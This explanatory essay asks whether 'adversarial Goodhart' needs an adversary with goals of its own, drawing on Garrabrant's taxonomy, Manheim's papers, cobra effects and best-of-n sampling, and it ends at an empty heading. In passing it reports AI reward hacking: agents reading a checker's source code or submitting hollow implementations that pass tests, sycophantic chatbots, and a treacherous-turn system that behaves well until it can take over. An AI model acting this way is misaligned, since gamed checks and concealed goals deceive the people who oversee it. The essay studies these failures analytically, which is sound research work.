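# Does adversarial Goodhart require an adversary with goals?

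## What are the two meanings of adversarial Goodhart?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. In AI safety, the usual reference is a taxonomy of four ways a measure can fail when used as a target. Three of them require only the person using the measure. The fourth, adversarial Goodhart, also involves an adversary, and writers disagree about what counts as one. Some mean a second party with goals of its own, while others mean anything that scores well because of the measure's mistakes.

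### Goodhart's remark

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to lower inflation and needed a more immediate guide for policy, so they began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank chose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns came in the aggregates the banks had targeted.

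At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

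Goodhart also gives a reason for the collapse, which is that people under a system of control usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities may also ignore manipulation by the people they regulate, because they want to claim a success. So Goodhart's account involved parties with their own interests from the start, although they need not wish the central bank any harm.

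The *true goal* is what the person using a measure wants, which for the central banks was low inflation. The *proxy*, or *metric*, is the measurable quantity they optimize instead, such as the growth of a monetary aggregate. The *evaluator* is the person, program or learned model that computes the proxy score. An *optimizer* is any process that picks or produces options with high scores, whether or not it wants or represents anything. A coach who signs the tallest applicant is an optimizer, and so is a program that generates a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

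### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished the four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a December 2017 forum post, and gave a basketball example of each. MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2018), uses V for the true goal and U for the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy U is the true value V plus random error X, then picking the highest U also tends to pick a high X, and V will be lower than U suggested. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

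Extremal Goodhart occurs because a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can break down at extreme values. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", would have struggled to play at all. He was that tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and starts practising basketball. (In this example skill is the proxy and height the goal.)

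In adversarial Goodhart, optimizing for a proxy gives other people a reason to correlate their own goal with it, which breaks the proxy's correlation with your goal. For example, if teams use height as a proxy for basketball ability, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height.

These mechanisms differ a good deal in how much harm they can do. Regressional Goodhart by itself is mild. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the arithmetic for the simplest case, in which V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The expected true value then rises with the proxy at the rate

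Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of U brings half a point of V on average, so the highest-scoring option is still the best bet. In *overoptimization*, further gains in the proxy come with losses in the true goal, so this kind of noise cannot be the only cause.

A proxy can fail without an adversary, as in Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal Goodhart, where no agent wants anything. The proxy U and the true goal V are correlated, but only points inside a large disc are possible. Suppose we draw *k* points at random and keep the one with the largest U. At first, raising *k* improves both U and V. As *k* keeps growing, the chosen point moves towards the spot on the edge of the disc where U is as large as it can be and V is back at its average of zero. The correlation then no longer matters, and the shape of the boundary determines the result.

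An adversary must work through one of the other mechanisms. Garrabrant points out that it can exploit extremal Goodhart, since a few worlds with extreme proxy values are easier to manipulate than all worlds. Adversarial Goodhart therefore differs from the regressional, extremal and causal categories, because it describes who is responsible for a proxy diverging from a goal rather than how the two diverge. A forum critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, tentatively objects that most of the taxonomy uses statistical definitions while this category depends on agents. This difference makes it hard to show that no case belongs to two categories.

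### Sugar and candy

Two cases about food illustrate the difficulty. Both build on a familiar story that the essay *Goodhart's Imperius* tells as an instance of Goodhart's law. Prehistoric primates that liked sweet things ate more fruit, got more vitamins, minerals and calories from it, and left more descendants. Because sweetness tracked nutrition, natural selection favored the preference. Much later, people learned to separate the sugar from the nutrients.

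When a person eats far too much sugar, the true goal is to be well nourished, the proxy is sweetness, the evaluator is the person's own sense of taste, and the optimizer is the same person choosing what to eat. Garrabrant classifies this as extremal Goodhart. The taste for sugar formed where sugar was scarce, and it is a poor guide to nutrition where sugar is plentiful.

Next, suppose that nutrients are limited and a second person wants a larger share. She knows that her neighbours choose food by its sweetness, so she invents candy and trades it for their fruit. Her goal conflicts with their true goal, because she gains the nutrients they lose. It doesn't conflict with their proxy, because the candy is sweeter than the fruit they gave up.

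In both cases, someone gets sugar and too few vitamins because of the same weakness in the same metric. But only the candy case involves a *rival goal*, meaning a goal held by a second party that differs from the true goal of whoever uses the metric.

### The two readings

The *rival-goal reading* is the view that adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with a rival goal. The *exploitation reading* is the view that any optimizer that scores high through the metric's errors is a case of adversarial Goodhart. The candy seller is an adversary on both readings. The overeater is a case only on the exploitation reading, where adversarial Goodhart overlaps with extremal Goodhart.

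Both meanings are in use. Manheim and Garrabrant developed the taxonomy into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which attributes the adversarial kind to "an agent with different goals than the regulator", the regulator being whoever acts on the metric. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) uses the term in much the same way. It calls the unintended results of honest attempts to optimize a proxy "naive" Goodhart, and reserves "adversarial" for cases where an agent deliberately exploits the proxy to pursue a different goal.

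Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) use the term in the other sense in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. They say adversarial Goodhart occurs when "an optimizer actively exploits the gap between proxy and true objective", and their definition mentions no second party. One of their examples is a chatbot that has learned from human ratings to be agreeable, so it goes along with an ambiguous request when it should push back. They write that the "training signal itself acts as the adversary".

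When Belenky and colleagues classify actual cases, however, they count fewer as adversarial than that definition allows. Their cases come from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs in which AI agents tackle command-line tasks, often by cheating the program that checks the result. An agent that reads the checker's source code to extract the expected outputs counts as adversarial. The 2,243 runs with "hollow" implementations, which pass the check without doing the real work, count as extremal, although they also score because of the checker's errors. The distinction seems to depend on the word "actively", and Belenky and colleagues do not say what it requires.

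Other texts fall between the two readings. Gao and colleagues say that adversarial Goodhart occurs when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", the policy being the model in training. Their definition requires ability but not a different goal, and they judged their own 2022 models too weak to qualify. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes agents that make a proxy worse "by intelligently manipulating it", and includes adversaries "that come from the system's own optimization". *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes language models that exploit gaps in regulations, without being told to, because doing so maximizes their reward. This is clearly exploitation without an outside attacker, but the paper calls it "emergent" and applies "adversarial" to outside inputs that elicit bad behaviour.

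Part of the trouble probably comes from a change in who does the optimizing. In the basketball story, the coach has the true goal and selects the players, who are separate people and might lie. In machine learning, the developer has the true goal but leaves the selecting to a training process, which produces a model whose outputs the evaluator scores. There may be no third party in this case, so a writer looking for the equivalent of the lying player must either conclude that there isn't one or treat the optimizer as the adversary.

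### What the word "adversary" runs together

An adversary in the ordinary sense, such as the candy seller, has three properties. She has a rival goal. She has an *evaluator model*, an internal representation of how her products are scored, which she can use to choose what to make. She also produces outputs that exploit the metric, meaning they score well because of its errors. Each of these properties can occur without the others.

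The critique of the taxonomy mentioned above gives an example of exploitation by itself, as part of a rough attempt to subdivide failures of delegation. A programmer was training an agent to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Inside the room, penalties were plentiful and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and collect a total of zero. It could learn this by trial and error and didn't need to represent what the programmer wanted or how the scoring worked.

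Two applicants to a basketball team illustrate the other combinations. One knows that the coach selects by height, but he wants the coach to choose the best team and reports his height honestly. The other wants a place whether or not he deserves it. He doesn't know that height matters, but happens to turn up in thick-soled shoes that make him taller.

| Case | Rival goal | Evaluator model | Output exploits the metric |
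|---|---|---|---|
| Candy seller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who overeats sugar | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Agent that leaves the room | None beyond its reward | Not needed | Yes |
| Honest applicant who knows the rule | No | Yes | No |
| Applicant in thick soles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent that reads the checker's source | Disputed | Yes, once it has read the code | Yes |

Under the exploitation reading, only the last column matters. The rival-goal reading starts with whether there is a rival goal, but that doesn't settle the case of the applicant in thick soles, who has a goal of his own and beats the metric, though only by luck. Garrabrant's original model would exclude him because its adversary knows which proxy is in use. The coding agent is harder to classify. It plainly learns how its work is scored and uses what it learns, but people who agree about every line of the transcript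 can still disagree about whether it also has a goal that differs from its user's.

The label also affects what people do about a failure. Garrabrant recommends dealing with extremal Goodhart by settling for a high-scoring option that stays within familiar territory. He suggests keeping the metric secret from adversaries that are not superintelligent, which would not help the overeater. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, David Manheim treats regressional and extremal failures as overoptimization mistakes that caution ought to prevent. He sets adversarial failures aside as arguably more important "but in very different ways".

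Which meaning is used matters for narrow AI services, which are systems that deliver bounded results for a task with bounded time and resources. Some of these services are *knowledge-poor*, meaning they have little information about the world outside their task, including their users and evaluators. If adversarial Goodhart requires a rival goal, a knowledge-poor service might avoid it by having no such goal. If exploiting the metric's errors is enough, the service's ignorance helps only to the extent that it keeps the service from finding those errors.

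## What do the defining texts require of an adversary?

The defining texts are Garrabrant's 2017 forum posts, his 2018 paper with Manheim, and a 2019 paper by Manheim alone. All involve a second party, but they differ on whether its goals must conflict with those of the person using the metric and whether it must know what the metric is. One part of the 2018 paper allows for an adversary that wants only a high score, which probably explains much of the later disagreement.

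### Garrabrant's adversary

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant supports his one-sentence definition with an abstract model. You want V, but you optimize a proxy, U. Another agent, A, has a different goal, W, which is "naturally opposed" to V because both depend on common resources. A knows that you optimize U, so it has an incentive to make large values of U coincide with large values of W. Large values of U then stop coinciding with large values of V.

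The model contains three stated conditions and one implied one:

- A has a goal that differs from yours.
- The two goals are opposed.
- A knows which proxy you optimize.
- A has some control over the situations in which the proxy is high (implied).

The definition of adversarial Goodhart requires an adversary whose goal differs from yours. It happens when adversaries tie "their goal" to your proxy, so an agent without a goal does not meet the definition.

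The opposition between V and W appears mostly in the illustration. Garrabrant had made it an explicit assumption in an earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, which he now considers deprecated. There V and W are contradictory, so any situation with a high W has a low V. In his example, an employer who wants a working product rewards programmers for lines of code. One programmer wants to be paid for slacking off all day, so he writes a script that generates random lines that do nothing. Their conflict is nearly total, since the employer gets no product from a programmer who never works.

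Basketball players who lie about their height fit this pattern less well. A player wants a contract and the team wants good players, so both get what they want when the team signs a good one. The definition seems to require something weaker than opposition. Some outcomes must be good for A and bad for you, and your choice of proxy must give A a reason to bring them about. If everything good for A were also good for you, A could tie its goal to your proxy without harming you.

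It is harder to drop the requirement that the adversary know the proxy. The one-sentence definition doesn't mention this knowledge, but it does mention an incentive, and a player who doesn't know that height matters has no incentive to lie about it. Garrabrant's advice to keep proxies secret from weaker adversaries also makes sense only if knowing the proxy is part of how the failure works.

Another of Garrabrant's remedies also reflects the adversary's need for control. The remedy is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have little influence over which option wins. Suppose you want to go to Mars, among other things. A complicated search for a good plan might return one that gets you there by building a superintelligence, which then kills you. (The adversaries here arise inside the search.) If you look only for the fastest way to Mars, any such addition might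 slow the plan down, and the plan would then lose to one without it. Garrabrant stresses that this isn't a good idea, but it is the only one he has. The fastest plan would probably involve more acceleration than a human body can withstand, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

The adversary can be the system that a developer trains. One of Garrabrant's examples is the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Here V is the system doing what humans want forever, and U is the system doing what they want in the training cases, where it lacks the power to take over. The system still has a goal of its own, W, which is whatever it wants to do with the universe, and its good behaviour in training is a means to that goal.

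### Regulators and agents

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator does not know enough to act on the true goal directly, so it accepts every state of the world in which the metric reaches some threshold. They define a Goodhart effect generally as a collapse of the relationship between the proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". Their optimizer is therefore the party with the true goal, not a training process that may intend nothing.

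"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" classes a metric's collapse as causal if the regulator's action causes it, and as adversarial if the action of an agent with different goals does. In one example, a teacher alters test scores, so the scores rise without anyone learning anything and the metric becomes useless. This is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator. According to a footnote, it is a different case if the teacher is an agent, and the paper discusses that case under the adversarial heading. The mechanism is the same either way, so an observer who saw only the altered scores couldn't classify the failure.

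Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial category in two. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent acts independently and has goals that the regulator doesn't know about or isn't wary enough of. The agent also does some selecting of its own, and they explicitly require it to know that the regulator will select by the metric. They don't require the agent's goal to oppose the regulator's.

In *cobra effects*, the regulator relies on the agent to do the optimizing and uses incentives to align the agent's goal with its own. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras and killed them for the money instead of hunting wild ones. The scheme ended with more cobras than before.

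The boundary between the two subcategories is not always clear. A reader commenting on *new paper expanding on the goodhart taxonomy*, a forum post about the 2018 paper, describes a grant-maker who wants practical applications and favours proposals that promise them. The researchers write about applications but go on doing theory. The reader classifies this as adversarial misalignment, which fits if the grant-maker is choosing among proposals. But a grant is also a payment, and if the payment changed the researchers' behaviour, they look more like the cobra breeders.

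### Campbell's law with eight players

The main example of adversarial misalignment is Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. He observed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

G_R and M_R are the regulator's goal and metric, and G_A and M_A are the agent's. X is the error in the regulator's metric. The agent chooses M_A after seeing which metric the regulator chose.

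To illustrate the equations, suppose a coach wants skilled players and judges them by a trial. G_R is 1 for a skilled player and 0 for an unskilled one. X is +1 for a player in good form on the day and −1 for one in bad form. The trial result is the sum of G_R and X, and the coach accepts anyone who scores at least 0. A scout decides which players to send, and he earns a commission on his own clients. G_A is 1 for a client and 0 for anyone else. The eight combinations of G_R, X and G_A are equally common among players.

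| Player | Skilled (G_R) | Client (G_A) | Form (X) | Trial result (M_R) | Scout's metric (M_A) | Would the coach accept him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

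If the scout sends everybody, the coach turns away players 1 and 2 and accepts the other six. Four of those six are skilled, so the trial, though noisy, raises the average of G_R from 1/2 in the whole group to 2/3 among accepted players. Three of the six are clients, so the average of G_A stays at 1/2.

Now suppose the scout sends only players with M_A = 1, who are clients in good form. These are players 6 and 8, and the coach accepts both. The average of G_A rises to 1, and the average of G_R falls back to 1/2. The coach would have done as well by picking players at random.

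The coach loses out because the scout not only favours his clients but also selects for good form, which is the error in the coach's metric. Favouritism alone would not cause this loss. If the scout sent all four of his clients, the coach would reject player 2 and accept players 4, 6 and 8. Two-thirds of the accepted players would be skilled, just as when the scout sent everybody. The scout has a reason to select for form, because otherwise the coach would turn away a quarter of his clients. He can do it only because he knows what the trial rewards.

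In this example the two goals are different but not opposed. If the coach demanded a trial result of 2, player 8 would be the only one of the scout's two candidates to get in, and both men would be fully satisfied because player 8 is a skilled client. The model therefore drops the assumption in Garrabrant's earlier posts that the goals are opposed, but its adversary still has a different goal and knows the metric.

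Not everyone would accept an adversary like the scout. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* gives a formal condition for adversarial Goodhart, which is that pushing the agent's goal upwards must push the true goal downwards. In Garrabrant's letters, this means

cos(∇W, ∇V) < 0,

where ∇W and ∇V are the directions in which W and V increase fastest. The condition holds when those directions are more than 90 degrees apart. The eight players don't have gradients, but the nearest equivalent is the correlation between being skilled and being a client, and it is zero. The scout would narrowly fail the test.

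*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses Campbell's name differently, distinguishing a "Goodhart regime" from a "Campbell regime". In the Goodhart regime, the agent moves effort from things the evaluation ignores to things it measures, but doesn't affect the evaluation. In the Campbell regime, the agent also uses resources to produce outputs that are harder to assess, so the evaluation covers less than it did before. The paper presents the Campbell regime as a conjecture.

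By that standard the scout belongs in the Goodhart regime, because he does not change the trial. The distinction depends on what happens to the evaluation, and an agent could fall in either regime with or without a rival goal. Improving the evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime, but it may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime if a capable agent can degrade the evaluation faster than its user can improve it.

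### An agent that wants only the metric

For cobra effects, Manheim and Garrabrant use a single equation:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M_R

The regulator adds the metric to the agent's existing goals. The paper describes two ways this can go wrong. In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent changes some other cause of the metric, such as by breeding cobras, that the regulator hadn't observed or had assumed to be constant. The paper calls this a form of causal Goodhart. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent simply selects hard for the metric, which produces extremal Goodhart or makes regressional Goodhart worse.

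The villager's old goal can make the scheme fail. Suppose he can hand in 12 cobras a week by hunting or 10 by breeding, and each cobra is worth one point to him. He also values his free time, and he loses 5 points of it by hunting but only 1 by breeding. Hunting is then worth 7 points and breeding 9, so he breeds. If he cared only about the reward, he would compare 12 with 10 and go hunting, as the authorities hoped.

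But suppose breeding produces 50 cobras a week. It now beats hunting 49 to 7 if the villager values his free time and 50 to 12 if he doesn't. The scheme fails even if he only wants to hand in as many dead cobras as possible.

The equation allows the old goal to be zero. The agent's only goal is then the metric, M_R, which the regulator supplied. Such an agent still fits much of what Manheim and Garrabrant say about adversaries. Their definition of the normal cobra effect refers to "incompletely aligned goals", which might exclude an agent aligned perfectly with the metric. But their definition of the non-causal effect omits this phrase and requires only that the regulator align the agent's actions with the metric and that the agent apply enough pressure for the metric to fail.

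Non-causal cobra effects may well be rare among people, who nearly always want something besides the metric, but they are easier to find in machine learning. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regulator modifies the agent's goal "usually via an incentive", which leaves room for other methods, and training a model to score well on a reward signal is arguably one. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes a setting of this kind, where automated research systems optimize an evaluator's score in place of the true quality of the research, which nobody can compute. He calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because the system optimizes it directly.

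This limiting case makes it easy to move from the rival-goal reading to the exploitation reading. A reader can start with an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, apply the cobra equation, and set the old goal to zero. This leaves an optimizer that scores high through the metric's errors and is still labeled "adversarial". Belenky and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the four categories but leave the second party out of their own definition. They don't explain how they got from one definition to the other, though the cobra equation is one possible route.

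To keep the two readings distinct, a rival goal has to be something the second party wants besides the metric it was given, such as the villager's free time or the scout's commission. The pure maximizer wants M_R and the regulator wants G_R, but that difference can't be enough to give the maximizer a rival goal. Every imperfect metric differs from the true goal, so every agent that wanted to score well on one would count as an adversary, and little would separate the two readings.

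If adversarial Goodhart requires a rival goal in this sense, the pure maximizer falls into one of the other three categories, depending on how the metric fails. Breeding cobras is causal Goodhart, because it raises the number of dead cobras without reducing the number of wild ones. If a model pursues a high score on a learned metric into unfamiliar cases, where the metric no longer tracks quality, the failure is extremal. If the model only picks the best of many noisy measurements, the failure is regressional.

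This classification of failures treats the agent as the regulator's instrument, so its actions count as the regulator's own. A teacher who acts as the regulator and alters scores commits causal Goodhart, and the same would apply to a program that alters them because the regulator built it to maximize scores. The disagreement about the limiting case is therefore partly about whether a system whose only goal is the metric is a second party. The equation doesn't settle this, because it describes what the agent optimizes after the incentive is in place, and both a villager and a trained program could satisfy it.

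Later writers have classified the pure maximizer differently. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim himself treats the non-adversarial categories as particularly important for preventing "near-term paperclipping". The phrase refers to a thought experiment about a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, whatever the harm to others. The machine is a clear example of a pure maximizer, and Manheim discusses it without calling it an adversary.

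*A Model of Goodhart's Law* explicitly reaches the same result by classifying a pure maximizer as "naive". Its adversarial agent wants a high score as a means to something else, perhaps gaining resources or avoiding being shut off. The author acknowledges that it is an open question whether anyone can clearly distinguish the two kinds of agent.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the adversarial category as one in which "adversaries attempt to game the chosen proxy". This summary keeps the adversaries but omits the requirement that their goals differ. Even with this shorter definition, the paper treats reward hacking, a goal-free form of exploitation in which an algorithm games its own reward function, as a related issue rather than an example of the category.

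### Five ways for several agents to fail

In a forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wrote that the 2018 treatment "focuses far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing". He replaced it with a list of five ways in which several agents can cause failures. The published version is *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019).

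| Failure | What happens | Does it need an opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents change the system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate | No |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible | No |
| Adversarial optimization | An opponent uses its model of a victim to pick cases that the victim judges badly | Yes |
| Input spoofing and filtering | False evidence reaches the victim, or true evidence doesn't | Usually |
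| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the system the victim runs on and changes its reward, data or output | Yes |

Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent's behaviour harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. The other agents may or may not be malicious. In accidental steering, the agents may even share a goal. In one of his models, each agent *i* pushes up its own variable, x_i, and can't see the others. Up to a threshold T, the goal they share equals a constant plus the sum of all the variables, but above T it equals the constant minus the sum.

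Suppose the constant is 0, T is 9, and each agent contributes 1. With nine agents, the shared goal has a value of 9. When a tenth agent joins, the sum reaches 10 and the goal's value drops to −10. The tenth agent acted as the other nine did and had the same goal. Manheim compares this to overfishing. Each group of fishermen sees only its local fish, and the whole fish population collapses once the groups' combined catch passes some level.

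Manheim also describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that, with no people in the loop, reacted to each other until they had priced an unremarkable biology book at tens of millions of dollars. Neither program was trying to harm the other. Commentators pointed out that a customer could exploit such badly built programs to get discounts, a possibility Manheim lists under input spoofing. The same weakness could therefore cause a failure with or without an opponent.

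A coordination failure doesn't need conflicting aims either. In one of Manheim's models, agents with identical reward functions bid against each other for a shared resource. The more they spend on winning it, the less they have left for using it. They would all be better off if they agreed to bid less.

Adversarial optimization is the entry closest to the original category, and its conditions are stricter than the general ones of 2018. The opponent must model the victim and intentionally select cases that the victim's own model handles badly or that promote the opponent's goal. In one example, the victim wants a quantity x to be high and the opponent wants it to be low, but the victim can see only a noisy measurement of x. The opponent knows which measurements are noisiest, so it can deliberately worsen regressional Goodhart by offering the victim cases in which a high reading is mostly noise.

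Manheim places Campbell's law here too, renaming the regulator the victim and the agent the opponent. He calls the opponent's choice of metric "purely parasitic" because the metric is a useful proxy for the opponent's goal only if the victim is also selecting. He had put the same example under goal co-option in the forum version, so he found it hard to classify.

Enron's conduct in electricity markets fits these conditions well. Some of these markets set prices with an optimization program whose criteria are public. The owner of a power plant or power line can move prices in its own favour by scheduling maintenance strategically, as Enron legally did. Enron wanted revenue, while the market's designers presumably wanted cheap and reliable power, and Enron knew how the program would respond.

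Cobra effects aren't among the five. Manheim says that incentive payments are not fundamentally different from the other failures but can create or magnify any of them, and that cobra effects can also lead to the simpler single-agent failures. This makes the pure metric maximizer easier to classify. A regulator who builds one has set a bad incentive, and the resulting failure can be extremal, regressional or causal without any opponent. The 2019 paper doesn't discuss this case directly, though, and the 2018 paper puts cobra effects under the adversarial heading.

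Manheim also notes that his multi-agent cases implicitly exclude strongly boxed systems, which their builders have cut off from the outside world, and oracles, which only answer questions. He meant the list for systems that act on a shared environment, so it can't show by itself what a more isolated system would do to its own evaluator.

### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the adversarial category because it "seems too broad to be that useful" and because it depends on agents, while most of the taxonomy is statistical.

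The author partly withdrew both. In the author's revised view, Goodhart's law has many sides and no single formalism seems to capture it, so a mixture of definitions may be the best anyone can do. The author also decided that adversarial Goodhart is a good category, although it is still much broader than the others and would benefit from subdivision.

The proposed subdivision covers the ways a person with a goal V, who must delegate to an agent with a goal W, might get the agent's incentives U wrong. The best-scoring outcome may not be what the person wants. Even if it is, the incentives along the way may point in the wrong direction. For example, if a tax takes 15% of a person's total income when it exceeds some amount and 10% otherwise, somebody just above the line would do better to earn less. The agent may also corrupt the information that the person relies on. At Fannie Mae, the American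 mortgage company, bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate their accounts.

These distinctions are useful, but they don't all need a W distinct from U. The proposal illustrates bad incentives with the agent from the previous section that learned to walk out of the room. That agent's only goal was the reward the programmer gave it, so W was simply U. The proposal was meant to divide up cases involving a second party's goal, but it also includes this agent, which only maximizes the metric.

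Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had been open about the adversarial category being less clear than the others and needing more work. He then summarized a key point of the 2019 paper, which is that whenever several agents produce a failure, the metric fails in one of the ways it could fail for a single agent, because of either "misaligned goals" or a lack of coordination. He agreed that many, but not all, of these failures arise when one party delegates to another. Some are tragedies of the commons, like the overfishing, and in others one agent corrupts another more directly.

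Treating the adversarial category as a description of only the cause of a failure is a good answer to the complaint about mixed definitions. A single case can then be both adversarial and extremal, so nobody needs to show that the categories exclude each other. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* follows this approach by listing the mechanisms of failure separately from the processes that cause them.

The reply works less well against the complaint about breadth, because "misaligned goals" has two meanings. In the narrower one, the agent wants something besides the metric, like the scout with his commission. A pure metric maximizer is then an ordinary single-agent failure, and removing every rival goal would rule out misaligned goals as a cause. People who work on AI safety commonly use the broader meaning, which also covers an agent that wants exactly what a wrong metric rewards. Misaligned goals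 then remain a cause as long as the metric has errors that the optimizer can reach.

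## Can an optimizer with no aims of its own exploit a metric's errors?

An optimizer with no aims of its own can exploit a metric's errors. It does so whenever it comes across outputs that the evaluator overrates and keeps them because of their scores. It doesn't have to want a high score or know that the evaluator makes mistakes. The harm depends mainly on the kind of errors the evaluator makes and how long the search goes on.

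### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

The simplest example is *best-of-n sampling*, a common way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw *n* answers to the same question from the model.
2. Compute the proxy score of each answer.
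3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one answer in 1,000, so that any such answer outscores all the normal ones. The procedure then returns a bad answer whenever the pool contains at least one. A single draw avoids the bad answers with probability 0.999, so the chance that a pool of *n* contains one is

1 − 0.999^n.

This is about 10% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000.

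Suppose also that overrated answers are worthless, the true quality of normal answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator ranks normal answers perfectly. The best of *n* normal answers has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so the average quality of the returned answer is 0.999^n × n/(n + 1).

| Draws (*n*) | Chance of an overrated answer in the pool | Average quality of the returned answer |
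|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at 31 draws, and beyond about 700 the user would do better to take the model's first answer. This overoptimization comes only from increasing *n*, the number of draws. The model produces each answer the same way whether it draws one or 10,000, and the selection step only compares scores. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that optimizers in general "need not explicitly represent the evaluator's weakness", because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to select for outputs that exploit it.

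If the evaluator overrates a bad answer, the procedure returns that answer, whereas underrating a good answer usually does little harm because the procedure returns another good one. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

An evaluator can therefore be accurate on average and still choose badly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that when an evaluator picks from 64 draws, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of the model's output by the evaluator's ranking. Errors confined to that 1% would hardly affect a test of average accuracy, but they could determine which answer the user gets.

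### Searches that build on earlier successes

Best-of-n sampling starts over with each question. An evolutionary algorithm instead copies the candidates that scored well, makes random changes to the copies, scores them and repeats. Gradient training adjusts a model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, then draws new outputs from the adjusted model. Evolutionary algorithms and gradient training both start each round from the results of the last one, so they can reach outputs that best-of-n sampling would almost never find.

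Suppose an exploit requires five features, each of which appears independently in one random output in ten. All five appear together in one output in 100,000. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, a process that finds and keeps one feature at a time needs about ten tries per feature, or 50 in total.

The shortcut disappears if the score rises only when all five features are present, because there are no partial successes to keep. Step-by-step search is therefore most likely to find errors that it can approach gradually, such as an evaluator's tendency to give a slightly higher score for each extra paragraph.

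Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moves a model from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n sampling it equals

log n − (n − 1)/n,

so even 60,000 draws produce a divergence of only about 10. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards high-scoring outputs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

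A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean a lot of damage. Wahi notes that a model can move a long way in directions where the evaluator remains accurate, while a small change can reach an error close to the starting point. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the model and to overoptimize it. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' results were much more alike.

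Training a model or revising a prompt that a system reuses can also make an exploit permanent. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, didn't change.

### Measuring overoptimization

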